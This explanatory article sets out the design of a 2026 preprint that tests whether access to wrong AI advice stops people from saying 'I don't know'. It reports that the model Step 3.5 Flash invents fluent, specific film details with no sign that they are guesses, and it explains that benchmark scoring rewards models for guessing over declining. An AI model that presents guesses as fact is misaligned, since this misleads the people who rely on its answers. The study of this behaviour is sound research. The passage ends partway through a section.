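# How the July 2026 study of wrong AI advice by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro was designed

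## What the study asked and how its five experiments fit together

AI assistants such as ChatGPT have made looking things up nearly effortless, and they give a fluent answer to almost any question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether this makes people less willing to admit ignorance. They ran five online experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to advice from an AI system, and the researchers had chosen questions for which this advice would usually be wrong.

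In all five experiments, people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions than people without access, but got fewer right in the three experiments that scored correctness. Small payments for accuracy undid only part of the harm.

### The authors and the preprint

Chiara Marcoccia works at the École Normale Supérieure in France, according to The Next Web's report on the study, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Walter Quattrociocchi is a full professor at Sapienza University of Rome, where he leads the Center of Data Science and Complexity for Society. He is known for research on how misinformation spreads. Valerio Capraro is an associate professor of general psychology in Milan, according to his University of Milano-Bicocca staff page, *Capraro Valerio*. All three designed the experiments. Marcoccia and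 Capraro analysed the data and wrote the first draft.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro interpret their results using a concept from earlier work in which Quattrociocchi took part. They call it "epistemia", the habit of accepting what an AI system produces because it sounds plausible, without checking it. This prior view matters more for their interpretation than for the raw comparisons, which others can rerun because the data, analysis code and exact instructions to participants are online.

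Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro posted the paper on 15 July 2026 on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. A week later, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. No revised or journal version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Capraro's staff page lists four journal articles from 2026 and not this one, but this is weak evidence because the page lists only five items.

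### The question

Marcoccia and colleagues asked whether having an AI answer available changes whether people answer at all, a step before the more familiar question of whether advice makes answers better or worse. The Next Web discusses the study alongside work from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where researchers coined the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting wrong AI answers and feeling more confident as a result. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to detect a narrower effect, in which people who would have given no answer now give one.

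Participants typed their answers freely and could decline to answer. The researchers call declining "judgment suspension". A forced-choice quiz can't detect it, because someone who has no idea must still tick a box. A participant suspends judgment on a question by typing "I don't know" or something equivalent, leaving the field blank, or typing at random. Each participant's score is the share of the six questions on which they do this, so someone who declines two scores 0.33.

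The measure is based on a simple model of how people decide to answer. Someone asked to name the colour of a football shirt answers if their confidence exceeds a threshold they have set for themselves. A ready-made answer could raise their confidence or lower the threshold. Marcoccia and colleagues lean towards a lower threshold, but they leave the mechanism open. People might trust the AI, they might find it easier to commit to an answer when one is already on the screen, or the fluent text might prevent the doubt that would normally make them pause. The experiments can show that people answer more often, but not which of these is the reason.

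### Why the advice had to be wrong

The main obstacle for a study like this is that following good advice is sensible. Suppose a person who would decline to answer four of the six questions on her own gets an assistant that is right nine times in ten. If she always follows it, she answers all six questions and on average gets between five and six right. Her "I don't know" count drops from four to zero, but her judgment is sound because the source she relies on is reliable.

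If she also follows an assistant that is wrong nine times in ten, her "I don't know" count again drops from four to zero, but on average she gets less than one question right. Because the count is the same in both cases, it can't by itself show whether a person is delegating wisely or has stopped judging. When the advice is bad, though, better answers can't explain the drop.

Marcoccia and colleagues therefore made sure that the advice was usually wrong. It came from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions by generating text. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, which means they generate made-up answers worded as fact. One of the six questions is about the pet of Asenath, a character in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The pet is a cat, but in the answers the researchers saved from their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, it is a capuchin monkey,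 a falcon or a dove, each time with a supporting detail.

Marcoccia and colleagues say they designed the questions to trip the model up and chose the model because it was easy to build into their survey software. The Next Web reported instead that they used it because it was usually wrong. Anyone who wants to copy the design should follow the researchers' account, because the bad advice comes from pairing these questions with this model. A different model might well do better on the same six films.

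Participants see the advice but not its track record, so relying on it could seem reasonable to them. It is therefore debatable how much of the obstacle the wrong answers remove.

### How the comparison works

In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned who got access to the AI. If participants had chosen their own group, those who like asking chatbots might also have been those who know less about films, or who would rather guess than admit they don't know. Random assignment spreads these traits about evenly across the groups. If the difference in how often the groups decline to answer is then larger than chance would produce, it comes from access to the AI.

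The researchers offered no AI advice to the control group ("baseline" in the preprint). This group shows how often people decline to answer these six questions without such an offer. Without this comparison, a low rate of "I don't know" among the other participants would be little evidence that the advice had an effect, since the questions might have been easier than the researchers thought.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the AI, but in four of the five experiments those with access could ignore it on any question. The AI group's averages include the people who did so. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having access to AI advice, whether or not people used it. This access effect is the right quantity for the study's question, but it differs from the effect of reading the advice.

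The authors also preregistered four of the five experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypothesis, outcome measure and analysis in a public, dated file before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it much harder to try several analyses and present only the one that worked, or to present a surprising result as a prediction. For the first experiment, they correctly predicted that people with AI access would decline less often. For the last three, they predicted that money would do less to make people decline when the AI was available than when it wasn't, but none of the three experiments supported this.

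(A warning for anyone who opens the preprint: its description of the method also calls the saved AI answers "pre-registered responses". There the phrase means only that the researchers had recorded the answers beforehand.)

### The five experiments

The five experiments are numbered 1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4. "Stakes" means the payment rule, under which participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

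| Study | Participants | AI advice | Stakes | What the researchers measured | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | None | Declined answers | Yes |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | None | Declined answers | No |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | For about half; rule stated once, before the task | Declined answers, correct answers, confidence | Yes |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | For about half; reminder at every question | Declined answers, correct answers | Yes |
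| 4 | 853 | Recorded, on screen unasked | For about half; reminder at every question | Declined answers, correct answers | Yes |

Each experiment after the first changes something about the one before it. Marcoccia and colleagues explain the reason for the change in Study 1b, but for the later experiments the reader has to infer part of the reasoning from the change itself, which isn't hard.

Study 1a tested the basic question. Participants in the AI group could send any of the six questions to the model, which generated its replies live. People normally use chatbots this way, but it made the experiment harder to control. A live model can lag or fail under heavy load, so some people in the AI group may have asked for advice and received nothing, or only part of an answer. The model also generated a new reply each time, so the researchers could not control what each person read.

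Study 1b dealt with that by replacing the live model with recorded advice. The researchers had saved three of the model's answers to each question from Study 1a, and participants who asked for advice now saw one of the three at random. Everyone who asked got a complete reply. The errors were still the model's own, so the effect can't be attributed to the researchers writing unusually persuasive falsehoods. Because Study 1b also repeated Study 1a with new participants, the researchers did not preregister it separately. The effect appeared again, so the Study 1a result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

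Neither study rules out that the participants didn't care about being right. They received £0.30 whatever they typed, so a wrong answer earned as much as "I don't know", and copying the AI may have been the quickest way to fill in the field. Study 2 tested this by tying money to accuracy. It had an AI advice group and a control group, each in a version with stakes and a version without, which made four groups in all. This design can show whether the effect of AI access depends on the stakes, which statisticians call an interaction. Detecting a small interaction takes more people than detecting a plain difference between two groups, so the sample grew from about 300 participants to more than 800.

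Study 2 added measures of correctness and confidence. Correctness was the share of all six questions that a participant got right, which shows whether answering more questions meant getting more of them right. For confidence, participants rated how sure they were of each answer from 0 to 100. These ratings bear on the same worry about people who don't care, since someone who copies an answer just to finish has little reason to report being sure of it.

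Participants in Study 2 read the payment rule once, before they started. Some may have forgotten it by the fourth question, in which case a weak effect of money would have more to do with memory than with motivation. Study 3 therefore repeated the rule on screen at every question. It also dropped the confidence rating, but Marcoccia and colleagues don't say why.

The second change, dropping the confidence rating, may have made participants more likely to decline to answer. Among control participants with no money at stake, to whom the reminder did not apply, the rate of declining in Study 2 was little more than half the rate in Study 3. The preprint does not make this comparison, though its tables contain both figures. The rating question is the obvious explanation, since having to say how sure you are after each item may nudge you into giving an answer. The two samples could also have differed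 in some other way. For participants who played for money, both the reminder and the rating changed between the studies, so the design can't separate their effects.

In the earlier experiments, people in the AI group chose whether to ask for advice. Asking may itself have made them more likely to answer. Someone who requests advice has already half decided to answer, and may feel silly typing "I don't know" afterwards. Study 4 removed the choice. The recorded advice appeared automatically next to every question, and everything else stayed as in Study 3. This is also closer to how people now come across AI text without looking for it. The Next Web compares it to Google's search page, where AI summaries have replaced links.

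All five experiments used the same six questions and the same model. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. From Study 1b onwards, they screened out anyone who had been in an earlier round, because returning participants would have seen the questions before. The effect therefore appeared in five separate sets of people. This doesn't show that it would hold for other questions, but Marcoccia and colleagues expect it would, because they think what matters is having a fluent answer available, whatever its topic. They are more cautious about the quality of the advice. None of the experiments included a group that got mostly correct answers from the AI, and the researchers list this as the main thing they have not tested.

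## Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues needed questions that a large language model would get wrong without tampering, whereas some experimenters plant errors by giving a model hidden instructions. They wrote six questions, all about things visible on screen in a film.

| Film | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Asterix and Obelix* | What animal is on the bow of the pirate ship? | A sea monster or a griffin |
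| *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | What is Agatha's signature hairstyle? | A crown braid, also known as a milkmaid braid |
| *Bend It Like Beckham* | What colour is the team's uniform? | White and red |
| *Like a Cat on a Highway* | What vehicle does Monica drive? | A blue 2008 Toyota Aygo |
| *Momo*, by Enzo d'Alò | What colour is the turtle? | Green, with a brown shell that glows blue when it uses magic |
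| *Joseph: King of Dreams* | What pet does Asenath have? | A grey-brown cat named Akia |

The correct answers come from the preprint's supplement, which doesn't list the scenes that support them. The researchers also accepted looser answers from participants, such as "a car" for Monica's vehicle.

### The selection rule

The researchers looked for details "minor enough to be largely absent from the text available online". Many reviews and summaries describe the plot of a well-known film, so a model trained on web text can learn it. Far fewer people write down what car a character drives. Someone who has watched the film may still remember the car, so a question about it puts the model at a disadvantage.

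Step 3.5 Flash filled gaps in its knowledge with details that suit each film. In the recorded advice, it said the animal on the pirate ship was a boar, a crocodile or a wolf, and it justified the crocodile by the film's Egyptian setting. It said Agatha had finger waves and added that these were popular in the 1930s, when the film takes place. It said Monica drives a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo or a vintage Fiat 600, which are all Italian cars, and the film is Italian. These guesses are sensible, and their wording doesn't show that they are guesses.

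### Why models guess instead of declining

Language models often guess when they could answer "I don't know." The preprint cites a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this guessing to how developers train and score models.

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This works well for patterns, such as grammar, and for facts that recur, such as the capitals of countries. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday appears in the training text once or never, the model has little information about it and produces a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors in a simplified case. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first training should get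 at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Their more general proof compares a model's error rate when it writes with its error rate when it sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements are valid, and the sorting is based on the probability the model assigns to each one. The error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in sorting, minus two corrections. The first reflects how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. The second is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which for a birthday is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong.

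Kalai and colleagues don't discuss film questions, but the ratio is useful for choosing them. A guess at the colour of a cartoon turtle will sometimes be right, because only a handful of colours are plausible. A guess at the model of a car is less likely to be right, because there are hundreds of possibilities. Questions with many plausible answers are therefore safer if the advice has to be wrong.

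After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores zero, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. In an example Kalai and colleagues give from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

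Penalties change this. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. (The stakes in Studies 2 to 4 follow the same rule, in units of ten cents.)

At one point, Marcoccia and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the claim that a language model must always produce an output and does not itself suspend judgment. Kalai and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that guessing is a side effect of incentives and that models can learn to decline to answer.

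Results from recent models support this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, measures a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In early December 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a model evidently doesn't need wide knowledge to decline to answer. An older Artificial Analysis ranking, from when GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, used an earlier set of questions, and the lowest rate was 17%.

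The researchers needed a model that would guess when it didn't know the answer. If it declined, participants who asked for advice would read "I don't know" instead of wrong advice, which would spoil the design just as a correct answer would.

### What a usable question needs

The model has to get each question wrong nearly every time. Marcoccia and colleagues say that Step 3.5 Flash did so "almost without exception", but they report neither a failure rate nor the number of attempts. The rate can't be calculated from the 18 recorded answers either. The researchers describe these as three incorrect answers to each question, which suggests that they selected answers that were wrong.

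Even so, one of the three recorded replies about the turtle gave its color as green, which the researchers' list accepts as correct. A reply about the football team described it in white with dark blue trim, so a participant who copied only "white" would also have been marked correct. Anyone building a similar study could avoid this by asking the model each question fifty times, through the same connection that participants will use, and publishing the counts.

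Kalai and colleagues tried a remedy for guessing on four leading models, and the same method could serve as a quick screening test for questions. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. For each of the six film questions, the three recorded answers from Step 3.5 Flash contradict one another, as guesses would, though the researchers may have picked those answers for variety. Agreement between answers would prove less, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

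Some people also have to be able to answer the questions, because bad advice can't lower scores if the control group gets nothing right. But if nearly everyone could answer, hardly anyone would have a reason to say "I don't know". In the control groups without stakes, participants got about 27% of the questions right, or between one and two out of six. They declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the study, so the AI had room to change both rates.

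Lucky guesses may account for much of that average. *Like a Cat on a Highway* and *Momo* are Italian films, and from Study 1b onwards the researchers recruited only people based in the United States. Most participants had probably seen neither film, so "I don't know" was the natural answer. But someone guessing could easily say that a turtle was green or that a vehicle was a car, and both answers counted as correct.

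Marcoccia and colleagues write that the access effect held for both widely seen and obscure films. Readers can't check this from the preprint because its statistical tables give only averages over all six questions. Someone could use the data online to break the results down by question, which would show whether the two Italian films account for much of the declining.

Finally, the researchers must be able to defend one answer as correct. The pirate ship question doesn't meet this requirement. Asterix is a comic series with several film adaptations, and the question doesn't specify which one. When the researchers put the question to Anthropic's model Claude, it cited the official Asterix site and replied that the illustrator, Albert Uderzo, changed the figurehead from album to album. By accepting answers including a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon and a bird, the researchers more or less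 conceded that no single answer is correct. The turtle question has a milder version of this problem. The turtle has three colours, depending on where and when you look, and the researchers accepted any of them.

The questions about Agatha's hair, the football uniform and the cat have no obvious defect. The question about Monica's car has a definite answer but was put to the wrong audience. These flaws do little to distort the comparison of how often people declined, because everyone got the same six questions and access to the AI was assigned at random. They matter more when the 27% is used as a measure of what people knew.

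### Step 3.5 Flash

The Chinese company StepFun built Step 3.5 Flash mainly for coding and for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. According to StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) but uses only about 11 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which makes it fast for its size. It scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%.

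Its recall of facts was much weaker, though ordinary for a model of its kind. Before its final rounds of training, it scored 31.6% on SimpleQA. StepFun presents this as a strength, because a DeepSeek model more than three times its size scored 27.0%. The best of the six models in the comparison, Kimi-K2, scored 35.3%, so all of them missed most of the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues give two reasons for using Step 3.5 Flash. It was easy to build into Qualtrics, their survey software, and their introduction says they wanted to study systematically unreliable advice. The Next Web therefore had grounds for reporting that they chose the model for its errors. The preprint does not make clear whether they chose the questions or the model first.

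They also don't explain what made the model easy to embed. StepFun's model card, *Step 3.5 Flash*, suggests some likely reasons. Other software can send the model a question and receive the answer with a few lines of code, using the same tools as for OpenAI's models, and the online service OpenRouter was offering a free trial.

StepFun also lets anyone download the model and run it on their own hardware, which helps replication because a downloaded copy stays the same even if the company changes or withdraws the online version. This may matter soon, since Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.5 Flash 2603 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* already recommends a successor, Step 3.7 Flash. That page covers a version labelled 2603, so more than one version of Step 3.5 Flash may exist. The preprint's methods section doesn't specify the version or the settings, both of which would be needed for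 a faithful rerun.

Participants never saw the model's name, and the researchers see no reason to think that the choice of model influenced behaviour. Hiding the name kept a brand's reputation from affecting the results. It also meant participants had to judge the advice by their general experience of AI tools, so people used to a good assistant may have expected this one to be as good.

### How other models did on the same questions

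On 9 July 2026, six days before posting the preprint, the researchers tried the six questions on three better-known systems, ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They almost certainly didn't use this check to choose the questions, because six days would have left too little time to run and write up five experiments. The supplement contains one reply from each system to each question but doesn't mark the replies as right or wrong. The verdicts in the table come from comparing those replies with the researchers' list of accepted answers.

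| Question | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate ship | Right: sea monster or dragon | Right: dragon | No single answer: it varies by album |
| Agatha's hair | Right: milkmaid braids | Right: crown braid | Right: milkmaid braids |
| Team uniform | Right: red with white | Right: red and white | Right: white and red |
| Monica's vehicle | Wrong: a scooter | Wrong: no car of her own | Wrong: a Toyota Auris |
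| Turtle | Right: green | Right: green | Wrong: purple shell, pale skin |
| Asenath's pet | Right: a cat | Right: a cat | Right: a cat |

All three systems failed the question about Monica's vehicle, which Marcoccia and colleagues call the hardest. Claude came closest, citing the Internet Movie Car Database for a 2016 Toyota Auris, which is the right make but the wrong model. If a participant had copied only "a Toyota" from that reply, the researchers would have counted the answer as correct.

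On the other five questions, 13 of the 15 replies were right, though the preprint doesn't give this count. It fairly describes the models as "frequently correct" on these questions. The supplement's heading, "Several leading state-of-art LLMs hallucinate", makes the models look worse than the replies printed under it do. Claude's reply about the pirate ship is arguably the best of the three replies to that question, though it would earn no point.

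One reply per question is a small sample, and the three systems also had help. ChatGPT and Claude were evidently searching the web, where people had written down most of these details after all. ChatGPT displayed stills from *Bend It Like Beckham* and named websites as sources for Asenath's cat. Claude used fan costume guides for Agatha's braids and sales of film memorabilia for the football uniform. In Study 1a, by contrast, Qualtrics sent Step 3.5 Flash the question with an instruction to answer briefly, and nothing in the preprint suggests that the model could search.

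The systems also accept different kinds of input. Step 3.5 Flash 2603 accepts only text, according to Artificial Analysis, which noted in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash also accepts images, video and speech (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Details missing from written text are less of an obstacle for a system that can process images, but images don't guarantee a correct answer, as Claude said that it had based its purple turtle on images.

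The six questions are therefore "AI-hard" only in the sense that Step 3.5 Flash usually got them wrong when answering briefly and apparently from memory. The check doesn't show whether search or a better model made the difference, because the researchers didn't try Step 3.5 Flash with search or the other three models without it. If participants had asked ChatGPT the same questions that July, it would probably have given them good advice on five of the six.

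## Delivering the advice: live or recorded, on request or unasked

In Study 1a, participants could submit each film question to an AI tool. If they did, the survey software sent the question to Step 3.5 Flash with an instruction to answer briefly, and displayed the reply. Participants could then type the AI's answer, a different one or "I don't know".

This exchange is more limited than a normal chat, since Marcoccia and colleagues describe no way for participants to write their own message or ask the model whether it was sure. A follow-up question might have shown that some of Step 3.5 Flash's answers were guesses, because its answers to the same question varied so much. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team on how AI advice affects common biases, people could send a live model up to ten messages about a question.

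From Study 1b on, participants saw one of three recorded answers to a question, drawn at random, and in Study 4 they saw it without asking for it. The recorded answers are one or two sentences long, and none includes a warning that it might be wrong. One reads "Monica, played by Monica Bellucci, drives an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio", but Paola Cortellesi plays the part. Another gives Asenath a dove that appears "throughout the story, symbolizing peace and hope". A third gets Agatha's hair wrong and adds a "pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck", but the birthmark in the film is on her face and is shaped like Mexico. Details like these look like knowledge of the film to someone who hasn't seen it, though they might lead someone who has to distrust the rest of the answer.

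With no money at stake, participants declined to answer this share of the questions:

| Study | Delivery | Control group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% | 29 points |
| 1b | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% | 41 points |
| 4 | Recorded, unasked | 35% | 1% | 33 points |

In Study 1a, control participants declined an average of about two of the six questions, and participants in the AI group declined an average of 0.4. In Study 4, the AI group's average was below 0.1, or about one declined question for every 14 people.

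### Live or recorded

Live advice is closer to real use, and the model is wrong as often as it normally would be because nobody has selected the replies beforehand. But live requests can fail, as about 10% did in Study 1a.

Failed requests probably made the effect look smaller. A person who asks for advice and gets none is in much the same position as the control group, and if they leave the field blank, the researchers count that as declining. If participants submitted nearly every question and, after a failed request, declined as often as the control group did, failures alone would account for three to four percentage points of the AI group's 6% rate of declining. The remainder is close to the 3% rate in Study 1b, where no requests could fail. The preprint doesn't include this calculation, and the difference between 6% and 3% could also be partly chance.

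Failures could also have exaggerated the effect in two ways. After waiting for a reply that never came, some people might have typed anything to move on. Others might have quit the survey. Marcoccia and colleagues analysed only complete responses, so anyone who quit is missing from the results. If the people who quit the AI group would otherwise have said "I don't know", the remaining participants would look more willing to answer than the full group was.

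Dropout of this kind was a serious problem for BIT. Its live model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, took between one and ten seconds to reply. Of the people with no AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 83% of those who could choose to consult the model and 70% of those who had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The people who finished were younger on average than those who left, and less likely to have a job. BIT warned that under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse.

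The preprint's methods section gives the number of complete responses, but not how many people started in each group. By a rough calculation, 31% of the AI group would have had to leave to produce the whole difference in Study 1a, even if nobody left the control group and everyone who left the AI group would have declined all six questions. If 17% had left, as in the version of BIT's survey with optional advice, the difference would shrink from 29 points to about 13 under the same assumptions. Dropout on that scale seems unlikely in a survey of six short questions, and it would also have to be extremely selective.

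Study 1b more directly rules out broken or slow requests as the cause. Its recorded answers removed those failures, and people still almost stopped declining.

Study 1b has its own weakness, because the researchers chose the 18 texts and may have left out live replies that were correct or less persuasive. Study 1a avoids this problem, because its participants read whatever the model produced. Technical failures can't explain the results of Study 1b, so a sceptic would need a different explanation for each study, which is a good reason to run both.

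The difference grew from 29 to 41 points in Study 1b, but this is not good evidence that recorded advice has a stronger effect. About two thirds of the increase comes from the control group, which had no contact with the AI in either study and declined more often in Study 1b. This may be because Study 1b was limited to participants in the United States, a restriction the preprint first mentions for that study, and Americans are less likely than Europeans to have seen the two Italian films.

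Recorded advice also lets others repeat the experiment without access to the model, because they need only the 18 texts in the preprint's supplement. Researchers can check whether the effect depends on a particular wording by comparing people who drew different answers to the same question. With live advice, this comparison would require saving every reply, and few participants would have read the same one.

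Marcoccia and colleagues sensibly ran a live round first, to collect real replies and see the effect under normal conditions, and used recorded advice after that.

### What the offer of advice does

Participants in Studies 1a to 3 chose whether to ask for advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their own abilities were less likely to request advice from others. The people who asked in the film studies were therefore probably the ones who didn't know the answer, who are also the most likely to say "I don't know" when they have no help.

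When people can choose whether to consult the AI, the right comparison is between everyone who had that choice and a control group without the AI. Suppose 100 people can consult the AI about Monica's car. Ten know the answer and don't ask. The other 90 don't know and ask, and two of them still decline to answer. If researchers compared those who asked with those who didn't, they would find two declining against none, and might conclude that advice makes people decline slightly more. But without the AI, perhaps 45 of the 90 would have declined, so comparing all 100 people with a control group of 100 gives two declining against 45.

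Marcoccia and colleagues compare whole groups in this way, which preserves the random assignment. The resulting access effect is what matters to, say, a school deciding whether to put an AI assistant in its quiz software, because the school can offer the assistant but can't control whether pupils use it.

The access effect can be much smaller than the effect of reading advice if few people choose to read it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For half of the pairs, an AI verdict was on screen from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see the verdict, and they did so on only 26.5% of trials.

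In the film experiments, nearly everyone accepted the offer. In Study 2, participants with no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, or 91%, and those playing for money asked somewhat less often. With so much uptake, the offer and the advice have similar effects. If the option affects only people who use it, dividing the access effect by the share of questions on which people asked gives the effect of receiving advice where people wanted it. For Study 2 without stakes, this raises the drop in declining from 16 points to about 18. (This is again a calculation from the preprint's tables, not one the researchers report.)

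The assumption behind that calculation may be wrong, because an unused option could still change behaviour, for example by making "I don't know" feel lazy when help is one click away. The access effect includes any such influence, and none of the experiments can isolate it. A study could isolate it by adding a third group that sees the option but gets a message that the AI is unavailable.

### Showing the advice unasked

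Study 4 comes closest to measuring the effect of seeing the advice. It placed an answer next to every question, so random assignment determined who had the advice in front of them, not just who could ask for it. The researchers still can't be sure that everyone read it.

Kokje and colleagues found that participants agreed with the AI more often when they had requested its verdict than when it appeared by default, mainly on trials where the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues think people ask when they are undecided, which would make them more likely to follow the advice. If "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared for a similar reason, the effect should have been weaker in Study 4.

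The effect occurs even when people don't choose to ask for advice. The best comparison is between Studies 3 and 4, which differed only in how the advice arrived. Without stakes, access to the AI reduced declining by 30 points when people had to ask for advice and by 33 points when it appeared unasked.

These figures don't show that the two arrangements have equally strong effects, however. The AI groups declined 1.7% of the questions in Study 3 and 1.2% in Study 4. With rates this low, neither arrangement could reduce declining much further than the other, and the three-point difference comes mostly from the control groups. The two studies also used separate samples. A better test would randomly assign people to requested or unrequested advice within one experiment and use questions that some people still decline after seeing the advice.

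Participants may also take unrequested advice as a hint that the researchers want them to use it. An option to request advice puts less pressure on them, though perhaps not much less, given how many people used it.

In another experiment, with 86 participants, Kokje and colleagues tried a third arrangement, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not use. People first judged each pair of faces alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They then changed their answer on about 44% of those trials. A film quiz could similarly record a first response, which might be "I don't know", then show the advice and let people change their response. This would show who moved from declining to a wrong answer and who gave up a correct one. However, committing to a first response can make people less open to advice. When the face-matching AI was right and had disagreed with them, participants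 followed it less often than when its verdict was on screen from the start.

### What participants knew about the AI

The preprint does not report what, if anything, the researchers told participants about how reliable the AI was. The exact instructions are in the study's online materials and are worth checking when judging the results, because a single sentence in them could change how reasonable it was to follow the advice.

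*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies in game show transcripts, shows how much knowing an AI advisor's quality can matter. Participants who relied on a poor advisor without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done on their own, partly because they expected too much of the AI. Their performance recovered once they learned how effective it was. A good advisor helped participants whether or not they knew its quality.

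Vaguer information may help less. Kokje and colleagues told participants that the AI could sometimes be wrong but not how often, and people still did worse when its advice was wrong. They also describe an earlier experiment in which they told participants different accuracy rates while the AI's real accuracy stayed the same. People followed its advice more when the stated rate was high.

People can also learn from experience how reliable an AI is, but six questions give them little chance to do so, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't mention giving feedback on answers. The results therefore apply most directly to people who don't know how often their assistant is wrong on the kind of question they are asking. Adding a group that is told at the start that the AI gets most of these questions wrong would show whether people who know this go back to saying "I don't know".

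## Scoring the answers: declined, correct, wrong and confident

Participants typed their answers freely, so two of the three authors coded them by hand. The five experiments produced 18,792 answers, six from each of 3,132 people. In every study the coders marked whether the participant had declined to answer, and in Studies 2 to 4 they also marked whether the answer was correct.

### What counts as declining

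Before they started, the coders agreed that blanks, "I don't know" and random typing counted as declining. Any real attempt counted as an answer, even a hedged guess such as "green?".

The rule is simple to apply, but it counts different kinds of behaviour as declining. A blank can come from someone who thought about the turtle and gave up, or from someone clicking through the survey to collect £0.30. The preprint doesn't report how many of the declined answers were blanks or random typing, so readers can't tell how often people wrote "I don't know". This could affect the comparison between groups. If careless participants copied the AI when they had it and left the field empty when they didn't, some of the access effect comes from people swapping one quick response for another.

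As worded, the rule also counts some responses that express doubt as answers, such as "I don't know, but the AI says a falcon." Only someone with AI access could write that, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't say whether anyone did.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro describe the coders' agreement as nearly complete and attribute the few differences to slips, which the coders resolved by discussion. They give no percentage and no statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They also don't say whether the coders were blinded to which group each answer came from. Blinding could only have been partial, because an answer like "a capuchin monkey" reveals the group.

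The researchers had planned to check the coding with two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped this because both "proved unreliable on this classification task". This is a little odd, since telling "no idea" from "green?" looks easy for a 2026 model. The preprint doesn't explain how the models failed. If they were judged unreliable because they disagreed with the human coders, the disagreement rate was the result of the check, and it would have been better to publish it.

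None of this undermines the main finding about declining. In Study 3 without stakes, the two groups' rates of declining differed by 30 percentage points, or 1.8 questions per person. To produce that gap by mistake, the coders would have had to misread almost a third of the control group's answers, all in the same direction. Scoring correctness involves more judgment than scoring declining, because it depends on which answers the researchers accepted.

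### Which answers the researchers accepted

Some very loose answers earned a point. "A car" or "an old car" was enough for Monica's Toyota, any one of three colours for the turtle, and white or red alone for the football uniform.

Accepting loose answers is reasonable when people type freely, since someone who remembers a small blue car has remembered something. But it favours the control group. Suppose two people have never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway*. One has no AI and types "a car", which earns a point. The other reads the AI's wrong advice that Monica drives a Fiat 500, types "Fiat 500" and gets nothing, because the advice added a specific detail that is wrong.

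Only the second person has stated something false, but the scoring then measures how specific people are as well as how much they know, and the AI's advice is nearly always specific. A stricter list for Monica's vehicle, with "a Toyota" or "a blue car" as the least specific answers accepted, would have removed most of this difference.

### What a person who only copied would score

The accepted answers overlap with the 18 recorded replies. One reply gives the turtle's color as green, and another describes the uniform as white with dark blue trim. All three replies about Monica's vehicle also name a car.

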